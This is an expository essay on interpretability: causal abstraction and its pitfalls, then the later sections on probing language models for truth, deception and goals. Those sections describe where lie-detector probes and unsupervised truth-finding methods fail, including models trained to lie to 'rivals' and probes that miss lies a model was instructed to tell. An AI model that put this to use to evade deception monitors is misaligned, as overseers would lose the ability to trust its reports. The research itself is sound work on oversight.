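1. Run the algorithm on 2 + 3 + 4, but replace P = 5 with the value that P has for 7 + 1 + 6, which is 8. The algorithm now gives 8 + 4 = 12.
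2. Run the network on 7 + 1 + 6 and record the part of the activation that supposedly holds P.
3. Run the network on 2 + 3 + 4, copy in the recorded part, and see whether the network answers 12.

This is called an interchange intervention. The proportion of such tests in which network and algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The part that holds P is rarely a group of neurons, so researchers use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns an activation into a list of new coordinates. They apply φ to both activations, copy one or more coordinates from the second into the first, and apply φ⁻¹ to get an activation that the network can process. In distributed alignment search, the usual method, φ is a rotation trained to make the network match the algorithm as often as possible.

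Pîslar and colleagues could find each of the three numbers separately in the first four layers. By layer 11 they could find only the total. In the layers between, X + Y fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 can use X but not Z when it processes Y. None of the partial sums fitted perfectly, and the researchers think the network represents different quantities for different inputs. The algorithm whose only inner variable is the total fitted perfectly in every layer, but this is nearly trivial, because copying enough of one run to fix its answer will produce that answer. A perfect score is therefore informative only if the algorithm is a substantial hypothesis about the intermediate steps.

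### Any network can match any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could put them in a numbered list. This is true of texts and of digital images.
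- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some activation in that layer would make the network give that answer.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

All of these are plausible. The researchers prove that the second is almost certain to hold for transformers (the kind of network behind language models) with random starting weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, though it seems to hold in practice.

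The proof relies almost entirely on the choice of φ, which maps each activation to coordinates that each identify the whole activation. This is possible because there are only countably many activations, while the real numbers are uncountable. Since different inputs have different activations, any one coordinate is enough to determine the input, and so the value of any variable in the algorithm.

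When a researcher copies a coordinate from another input, the result has serial number 17 in some coordinates and 42 in another, a mixture that no ordinary input produces. The map φ must pair this mixture with some activation, but nothing so far determines which. We can therefore pick any unused activation from which the rest of the network produces the answer the algorithm requires. There are always enough of these, because the mixtures are countable while uncountably many activations lead to each answer. The network then agrees with the algorithm on every interchange intervention, but it does so because we used the algorithm's answers to build φ.

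This resembles Newman's objection, with a made-up map in place of a made-up relation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares it to arguments by Putnam and John Searle that naive definitions make it trivial for a physical system to run a program. Philosophers had hoped to avoid that result by requiring the system to have the program's causal structure. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough unless one also limits the maps.

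A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tried to learn such maps, using reversible neural networks as φ. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to output true if both pairs matched or neither did. When the maps were rotations, the algorithm that first checks each pair separately became much harder to find in the third layer. With more flexible maps, it fitted almost perfectly in every layer, and it reached over 80% accuracy in an untrained network with random weights. Another algorithm, which copies the first item, stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of their maps.

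They also used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, for the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest Pythia models they tested had learned this task, but flexible maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect for models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they don't solve the task. A match under flexible maps therefore can't show that a network uses the algorithm, since networks that couldn't be using it also match.

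The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss whatever a network represents non-linearly, while those who allow any map will find whatever they look for. Researchers have had much the same argument about how flexible a probe should be, and they never agreed. A very flexible probe may learn to compute a property itself instead of finding it in the network.

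### Thousands of explanations for one small network

There are problems besides exotic maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could list its possible explanations. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is, and answers 1 if either check succeeds. The inner variables in these two algorithms stand for different things.

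Interpretability researchers typically start with either part of the network or an algorithm. Those who start with the network look for a circuit, a part that gives the right answers by itself, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. On average, each had about 536 interpretations in which every neuron computed some logical operation and the operations fitted together.

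One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 or 0.6 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.3 as "true", and AND if we count only those above 0.8. Its activations are the same either way, so the choice depends on how we think the rest of the circuit uses them, which is often just as open to interpretation.

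One approach is to start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that match its variables under interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for this network and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. Together with the other approach, this gave 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network to compute several operations at once reduced the numbers, presumably because less of the network was idle, but only up to four operations. These are toy networks, and nobody can count the explanations of a language model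 this way. But the researchers also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't confined to XOR.

Related work reaches similar conclusions without counting. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one map exists between a given network and a given algorithm. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under interventions alone doesn't determine where in the network each variable is.

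### Linear maps and parasite features

The most common response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. A rotation can't send each mixture of coordinates to an arbitrary place, so the proof no longer works. Linear maps are also a reasonable choice because a later layer can easily read information that is stored linearly. This response assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly. They often seem to, but some small recurrent networks (which process their input one step at a time) don't.

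Sutter, Yao and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that linear maps can also find things that aren't there. Suppose a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and we add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but isn't connected to anything later in the model, so it can't affect the verb. Let g be the neuron's value, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let n be the value along the direction that controls the verb, negative for singular and positive for plural. Both words are singular, so let n = −0.5 for each.

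Instead of g and n, a rotation can use coordinates proportional to their sum and difference. The sum is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman", and the difference g − n is −0.5 for "man" and 1.5 for "woman". If we copy the sum from "woman" into "man" and leave the difference alone, we get g = 0 and n = 0.5, and the model will continue "the man" with "are". Copying the sum from "man" into "woman" gives n = −1.5, which keeps the verb singular. In these swaps, the verb is plural when the sum comes from "woman" and singular when it comes from "man", as if the model had a rule that women take plural verbs.

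Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. An intervention carries information from the first to the second along a path the network itself doesn't use. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs are separated clearly enough. They also find such a feature in Pythia-1B for the absurd rule about women and plural verbs, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

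Other parasites are more plausible than that rule. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. Other researchers had proposed that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, has an internal variable for this carry. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a two-dimensional plane in its activations that behaved like this variable. When they replaced the activations in this plane with those from a sum without a carry, such as 18 + 11, the model tended to lower the tens digit by one, giving 81 instead of 91. But the direction in the plane that distinguished sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. Removing the plane lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model evidently doesn't need this plane to add, although networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

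For real subject-verb agreement, the two directions could line up, and the sentences already lay on the side that matched their own verb. A researcher can therefore look for parasites by checking what the network does without intervention. This test is incomplete. Sutter, Yao and colleagues admit that it is hard to define when two directions are causally independent, and they rely partly on knowing that gender is unrelated to verb number. For an unfamiliar concept, a researcher may not know which connections to rule out.

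### Success on new inputs

Another way to exclude bad maps is to test them on inputs that weren't used to build them. The flexible maps for sentences about Juana and Kristi failed this test. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map with some names and tested it with others, its accuracy was low, presumably because it had memorised facts about particular names.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* argues that a good explanation differs from a match mainly because it predicts behavior in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes are the same, whether two faces are the same, and whether the answer is the same for both pairs. If the child compares each pair first, then a child who can also tell up from down should be able to do the task with arrows. Failure would suggest that the child's inner state stood for something narrower than sameness. The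 paper cites Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located with linear maps help predict how a language model will handle new versions of a task.

The parasite features passed an easier version of this test, on examples the researchers had held back from training, so new examples of the same kind are not enough. The inputs have to differ in ways that separate rival interpretations, such as "dog" and "fluffy thing", and researchers need to have those interpretations in mind before they can choose the inputs.

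This approach also assumes that we know which inputs belong to the task. A network might compare pairs correctly except for one pair, which it wrongly treats as matching. An algorithm with the same mistake built in fits this network perfectly, and so better than the algorithm for sameness. To say that the network represents sameness and made an error, we have to prefer the algorithm that fits less well, perhaps because it is simpler or because training would correct the error. This is the disjunction problem again, with "same, or this particular pair" in place of "dog or badly lit horse".

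In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) suggest a stricter standard that excludes algorithms that match only the network's outputs. An explanation must also match its activations at each layer. They argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation, which a proposed explanation should match. But comparing an activation with a variable such as "the inputs match" requires a map from one to the other, and Méloux and colleagues found that many maps pass their tests.

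One could also give up on a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that works. This position is reasonable and close to Egan's view of content, but it abandons the claim that the state represents one thing rather than another.

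### Putting activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for describing activations in words without labelled examples of what activations mean. One language model turns an activation into text, and a second reconstructs the activation from that text alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction similar to the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the texts become more informative as the reconstruction improves. Such descriptions might seem to avoid the need for a map, since a sentence such as "the model is planning a rhyme" already has a meaning.

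Natural language autoencoders can reveal things that a model's input doesn't mention. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them to twelve models that were hiding the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The secret word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text. The prompts used to ask for the secret contained none of the three words, which counts against the common objection that the describing model only paraphrases nearby text.

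Still, the reward doesn't require the sentences to be true. Suppose the first model swapped the words "cat" and "dog" in everything it wrote, and the second model read them in the same swapped way. The second model would reconstruct every activation exactly as before. The same holds for any reversible reassignment of words that both models share, so a correct description and one written in a consistent code earn the same reward. "Dog" stays tied to dogs because both models are language models that learned from human text how people use the word, but training for reconstruction can weaken that tie.

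Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence may contain enough information to pick out an activation while misdescribing what it does. In Chalnev's experiment, the descriptions could be used to find the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying those activations. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that explanations produced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method include false claims about the model's input text, and that these claims don't become rarer with training.

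Better training may help limit false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had the second model predict the range of activations that would fit a text, instead of a single one. This limited the growth of false claims during training without making the explanations less useful. But while researchers can check claims about the input by reading it, they need a probe or an intervention to check a claim that the model is planning something, and those methods have their own difficulties.

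### Inputs and outputs as more structure

A structuralist can object that none of these methods goes beyond structure. Inputs and outputs are additional items, and their causal links to activations are additional relations. On this view, probes and interventions succeed because they reveal a larger structure, which determines the content.

The mirrored face classifiers show why this fails. Suppose we add every pixel to the structure, along with its connections to the first layer and its distance from every other pixel. All these relations stay the same if we match each pixel in one network with its mirror image in the other. Adding the outputs doesn't distinguish the networks either, because both give the same output for the same activation, so every intervention on the activations has the same effect in both. Without names, the enlarged structures are therefore as alike as the original ones.

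Researchers can tell the networks apart only because they know what the added items are. They know which pixels are on the left of the picture and which photographs show a face turned to the left, without having to work this out from the relations. The photograph produced the activation whatever anyone says about it, so it is a mistake to call this knowledge more structure. Putnam's reply about causes fails for the same reason.

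*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* makes the same assumption explicitly. It says that an inner variable represents "these two faces have the same expression" because of its place in the algorithm, given that the inputs already represent the faces. If the inputs represented coins instead, the same variable in the same algorithm would represent that two coins match. Relations explain how the content of an inner state depends on the content of the inputs, but they don't determine what the inputs represent.

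Even these anchors don't solve the disjunction problem. If a direction stays inactive for a photograph of a hairless dog, knowing what the photograph shows doesn't settle whether the direction is a fluffiness detector or a dog detector that failed in this case.

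## What this means for detecting lies and deception

If a direction in a language model's activations represented truth, researchers could check whether the model's output matches it. They could look for such a direction by training a probe on statements they have labelled true or false. But people can't label statements on topics where the model's representations are more accurate than their own beliefs. Their labels also record what they believe, which may differ from what the model represents as true.

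### Truth by its logical form

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a language model's representation of truth without using labels. They argued that few other features of the model are likely to share truth's logical structure, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. One can then search the network for a feature with this structure, which is in effect Ramsification with the logic of negation as the theory.

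Their method is called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It starts with yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and writes out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word, so CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". It then trains a linear probe that turns an activation into a probability that the text is true. Let p⁺ be this probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average, over all questions, of

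(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This strongly affected only one model. The accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS didn't fall. This looked like evidence that the model represented the truth internally even when its answers were wrong.

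The loss doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood, because a perfect detector of falsehoods also has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues used labels to choose the reading with the higher accuracy. They add that conjunctions could in principle identify the correct reading without labels. But this would require knowing that the English word "and" means AND, since AND and OR have the same structure once we remove the names.

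### Other features with the same form

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that far too many features minimize the loss. Any property that divides the questions into two groups can provide one, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. A probe could give the "Yes" text probability 1 and the "No" text probability 0 if the number is even, and the reverse if it is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe's answers depend only on the number of letters.

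A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 for a question, replacing these with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses its answer, but the sum is still 0.1 away from 1. The confidence term also stays the same if we first correct it to treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. We can make this change for any set of questions, so whatever answers we choose, some probe gives them with the same loss as the original.

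Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these theorems show only that such probes exist. The probes may not be linear, or training may never find them. They therefore tested what CCS finds in practice by training probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When the researchers ended each prompt with one of two random words, "Banana" or "Shed", accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

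A further experiment used questions about the topics of short texts. In the prompt, Alice disliked capitalism and always gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answers about companies, though they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

Stricter logical constraints might exclude "Banana", but they probably wouldn't exclude Alice. Another person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, and representing what many different people believe probably helps a model predict text from the internet. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect methods that add further laws of logic to have the same problem. They also admit that their probes may have tracked whether the prompt used the same word twice, as in "positive" and "positive", or two different words, rather than Alice's opinion.

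Much of the information behind CCS's success came from the people who wrote its text pairs. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama 2 7B with only one term of the loss at a time. On five datasets where the full method reached 87% to 100%, the confidence term alone reached 81% to 100%, while the consistency term, which expresses the logic of negation, reached only 60% to 70%. The confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, and truth is likely to be such a direction if researchers write pairs that differ mainly in truth. CCS was unreliable on datasets whose pairs didn't isolate a single difference, and close to chance on two of them.

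### Labels that fit together

Later methods look for a coherent set of labels rather than a direction. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization, or ICM. It takes a collection of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and searches for the true-or-false labels that maximise

α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions.

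Here P is the probability the model assigns to label yᵢ for claim xᵢ after seeing the other claims and their labels as examples, and α is a weight. The first term rewards labels that the model can predict from one another. Labelling every claim true would also make the labels predictable, so the second term penalises contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same problem true.

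Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones for school maths and for questions about common misconceptions. ICM was about 80% accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for people. But it did no better than guessing on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to be impossible, in which the "better" of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing in the poems or in the model's training connects quality with the sun, so labels based on some other idea of a good poem would fit together at least as well.

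*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defends such methods by treating coherence as a kind of simplicity. The most coherent labels are those that a pretrained model can describe most briefly, and a pretrained model is our best guide to whatever produced its data. This is a sensible reason to prefer coherent labels when we have no other evidence, but a widespread false belief may also have a short description in a model trained on human text.

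Simpler methods can explain much of ICM's success. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. Even wrongly labelled examples show a model what the task is. Reusing the model's predictions as new examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap. They also noticed that ICM's rule for spotting contradictions used the correct labels in the dataset of misconceptions, which could have raised its accuracy there. When they ran the published code on a dataset of paired chatbot replies, the accuracy of the labels reached about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

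*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) introduces harder tests, using the method of reusing predictions instead of ICM, which takes much more compute. One test used claims from a fact-checking website, where political leaning and accuracy were uncorrelated. The task was to judge accuracy, but nearly every method's answers matched political leaning more closely. Another test mixed maths problems with political value judgements that have no agreed right answer, and the methods assigned about as much confidence to their answers on the value judgements as on the maths. These methods seem to find whatever distinction is most prominent to the model, which in the earlier tests happened to be truth.

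### Labels that fit two properties

Labelled probes have an anchor that CCS lacks, but the labels may fit more than one property. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game designed to create this ambiguity. The prompt tells a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. On ally trials, the true bit is always the prescribed answer, so a probe trained on these trials to detect the truth is the same as one trained to detect the prescribed answer. On rival trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are opposites.

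Jayabahu evaluates probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random trial with bit 1 higher than a random trial with bit 0. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards has an AUROC of 0. If a probe's AUROC for the truth on rival trials is a, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 − a.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. Probes trained on ally trials then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still contained the true bit when the model lied. The probes trained on ally trials had tracked something closer to the prescribed answer, or perhaps the answer the model was about to give, which was always the same in this experiment.

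But in two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained only on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) also reports probes that carried over from truthful contexts to untruthful ones. So training a probe on honest answers sometimes produces a truth detector, but the probe's success on more honest answers doesn't show that it is one. Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama 3.1 8B that differed only in the system prompt in their training examples. Neither made any mistakes on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

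The probes trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, which may account for part of their advantage. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probes may have detected a stored copy of the input rather than anything like a belief. Jayabahu tried versions in which the model had to work out the answer, but no model reliably deceived rivals in them.

### What existing lie detectors respond to

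von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for similar confusions in eight probes from earlier work. They put yes-or-no questions to three language models, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 personas who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a conspiracy theorist. This produced 8,916 answers. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as the default assistant.

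In the easier test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. A probe could pass by recognising the persona's prompt, which preceded only the false answers. In the harder test, the true and false answers both followed the persona's prompt. A separate test reversed the usual link between truth and obedience. In one example, the instruction was to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The test compared "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B and includes two versions of one of the eight probes.

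| What the probe learned to separate | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, outside a chat | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, as an assistant's reply | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
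| Characters who are honest or deceive someone | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| The new probe of von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

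Most of the earlier probes did well on the easier test, but several did much worse when both answers followed the same prompt. When the false answer obeyed the prompt and the true one didn't, all but one scored below chance, so they tended to rank the false answer higher. The exception scored only 0.196 on the easier test, where it mostly ranked falsehoods above truths. Two further tests separated truth from what the model was likely to write and from what a persona privately believed. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests.

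The new probe's training data included questions where the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. The researchers supplied both answers and labelled them by whether they were correct, so whether an answer obeyed the prompt no longer predicted its label. The perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, and the 0.976 on personas is better evidence. But there may be other confusions that nobody has thought to test. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 on the personas when both answers followed the same prompt.

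It is also debatable whether the personas' answers are lies. We wouldn't normally say an actor playing a flat-earther is lying. Von Klinski and colleagues chose their definition for safety, because a falsehood can harm a user regardless of why the model produced it. A probe that tracked the persona's beliefs would fail their test, but it might be the right tool for detecting when a character is insincere. As with the dogs and the badly lit horses, we have to decide what a probe is supposed to detect before we can count its errors.

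### The prompt behind the probe

Two of the probes in the table were trained on the same facts and almost the same instructions. The probe whose instructions used the word "untruthful" scored 0.824 on the harder test, and the one whose instructions used "dishonest" scored 0.438. The two probes were also fitted with different methods, so the wording may not explain the gap, but other studies show how much wording can matter.

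Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to tell whether the model had been instructed to be honest or deceptive, with the same factual statements following both instructions. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes detected deception, while the choice of layer explained 2.7% and the choice of facts 2.5%.

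The researchers tested the probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers. The standard wording averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single wording averaged 0.721. The average rose to 0.797 when they chose, for each collection, the best of the instructions they had written for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Some of that gain is probably luck, because they chose from 23 wordings after seeing the results. But in tests on artificial data, when the researchers knew the kind of deception in advance, probes matched to it often beat the standard one.

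Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception takes several forms and that organisations should choose probes for the forms that worry them. They also think the probes detect an intention to deceive, because the choice of facts made little difference. But the results would also make sense if each probe detected how closely a situation resembles the instruction it was trained on. A probe trained on lying under pressure would then do well on tests that involve pressure, whether or not the model intended to deceive.

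Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a direction depends on the wording of the prompts used to build it. The study concerns whether models represent that someone is testing them, but researchers build directions for truthfulness the same way, by subtracting the average activation for one set of prompts from the average for another. Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, which gives 36 pairs, and put the same tasks in each. Two directions built with the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. With different pairs, the cosine was 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees.

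Researchers have used such directions to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Across four models of different sizes, Noël found that the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the prompt's wording, so a researcher could have reported either trend. A direction that hardly changes with new examples may therefore reflect the prompt rather than the concept. About 27% of the variation in direction was common to all the wordings, so averaging the directions from many wordings might come closer to the concept.

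### Lies and honest denials in the same words

The words of a model's reply can also cause a probe to make errors. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) asked models to play deceptive and honest roles, then subtracted the average activation for the honest roles from the average for the deceptive ones. The best direction they found this way on Llama 3.3 70B had an average AUROC of 0.916 across several kinds of lie, while ordinary probes trained on one kind and tested on the others averaged 0.732.

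In one group of 139 lies, 125 were false denials of knowledge: the model said it didn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests had shown that it did. In most of the honest answers, the model claimed to know. Checking whether a reply denied knowledge therefore gave an AUROC of 0.916 without looking inside the model. A direction built from roles about knowing and denying flagged 88% of the lies, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials.

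Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Their three main role-play directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, but the top 2.5% of 1,000 random directions scored above 0.733 on the same replies. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so a random direction can probably pick up some difference between them.

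They had more success with a direction for knowledge. They wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 about unrecorded details of real places, which nobody could answer, and followed every question with the same scripted denial. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gave a direction that scored 0.793 on the identical replies. It also beat the random directions clearly on Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and narrowly on Qwen (0.602 against 0.584), but failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. The role-play results varied too, since one of those directions beat the random ones on Mistral.

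We can be less certain that this direction measures knowledge. A program that saw only the text of the questions could tell answerable from unanswerable ones 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect what kind of question the model received. Even if it does measure knowledge, detecting a lie also requires checking whether the model's output denies having that knowledge.

### Beliefs, intentions and internal variables

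In 2025, some interpretability researchers argued that we may generally be unable to read deception from one place. To deceive strategically, a system must act on beliefs about what its actions will lead to and what other people think. This describes the system from the intentional stance, whereas interpretability research describes the steps of a computation. Even with a very good account of those steps, we might not be able to tell which of them amount to deception.

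Sometimes an intentional description matches a single variable. A model's decision to refuse a request, for example, often corresponds to one direction in its activations. But an intention to deceive might consist of several simpler states, or the network might represent the same belief differently depending on how a question is phrased. An intentional description might also apply only to the organisation of the whole system. A chess program that searches through possible moves can be described as knowing that one move is better than another, although this knowledge lies in the search and no single part of the program records it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a similar point with the example of a visitor who sees all the buildings on a campus and then asks where the university is.

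On this view, many falsehoods aren't deception. If training makes a model always say that the sky is green, the model isn't deceiving anyone, because it would say so whatever it believed about its listener. These researchers suggest looking separately for the abilities a model needs to deceive, such as modelling the world, itself and the user.

Critics replied that this standard is too high. There is some evidence that models evaluate whether a statement is true separately from deciding whether to lie about it. If so, researchers could detect many cases where a model asserts something it represents as false, which would be valuable even without a general theory of deception. The first group accepted that some simple matches may exist, and that a labelled probe might work before anyone has such a theory, though someone still has to define lying to label the examples. They doubted that a method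 that works for "Paris is in France" would also work for "this safeguard is adequate". A model might also say what someone wants to hear without representing it as true or false.

The critics seem right that a partial detector can be useful, but its users need to know which part of deception it detects. The direction for knowledge could help expose false claims of ignorance, for instance, but it has no obvious use when a model confidently gives a wrong answer. The probes that rank false statements that follow instructions above true statements that violate them are more worrying. Someone who relied on one as a general lie detector could miss a lie because the model was instructed to tell it.

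## What this means for detecting goals

A language model could answer every question truthfully and still pursue a goal that its developers don't want. Researchers can't train a probe on labelled examples of the model's goals, because they don't know what the goals are.

### Searching for a goal by its axioms

Kaarel Hänni suggested a way round this in an online post inspired by the search for truth by its logical form. It is again a kind of Ramsification, but the feature has to obey the rules of preference instead of the logic of negation. These rules come from expected utility theory, which deals with choices between lotteries, such as an even chance of outcome A or outcome B. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximises the average of some numerical score, its utility, if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

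- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M, and some other mixture is worse.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them it prefers.

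Suppose a model reads descriptions of two lotteries. One can search its activations for a feature that scores which lottery is better, with a penalty whenever the scores break an axiom. Alternatively, one can search for a feature U that scores single lotteries and obeys the mixing rule:

U(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p × U(A) + (1 − p) × U(B).

Hänni hadn't run these experiments and acknowledged a big limitation, which is that the expectation of any quantity obeys these rules. Suppose a model is helping a charity choose between two plans. Plan A treats 2 patients and leaves $7 million in the bank, while plan B treats 10 patients and leaves $1 million. One feature in the model tracks the expected number of patients treated, and another tracks the expected millions left over. For a 50/50 gamble between the plans, the first feature is (2 + 10)/2 = 6 and the second is (7 + 1)/2 = 4.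 Both obey the mixing rule, but the first ranks B above A and the second ranks A above B. The model needs both features to give good advice, whatever its goals are. Adding more plans wouldn't help, because both expectations obey the rule however many plans there are.

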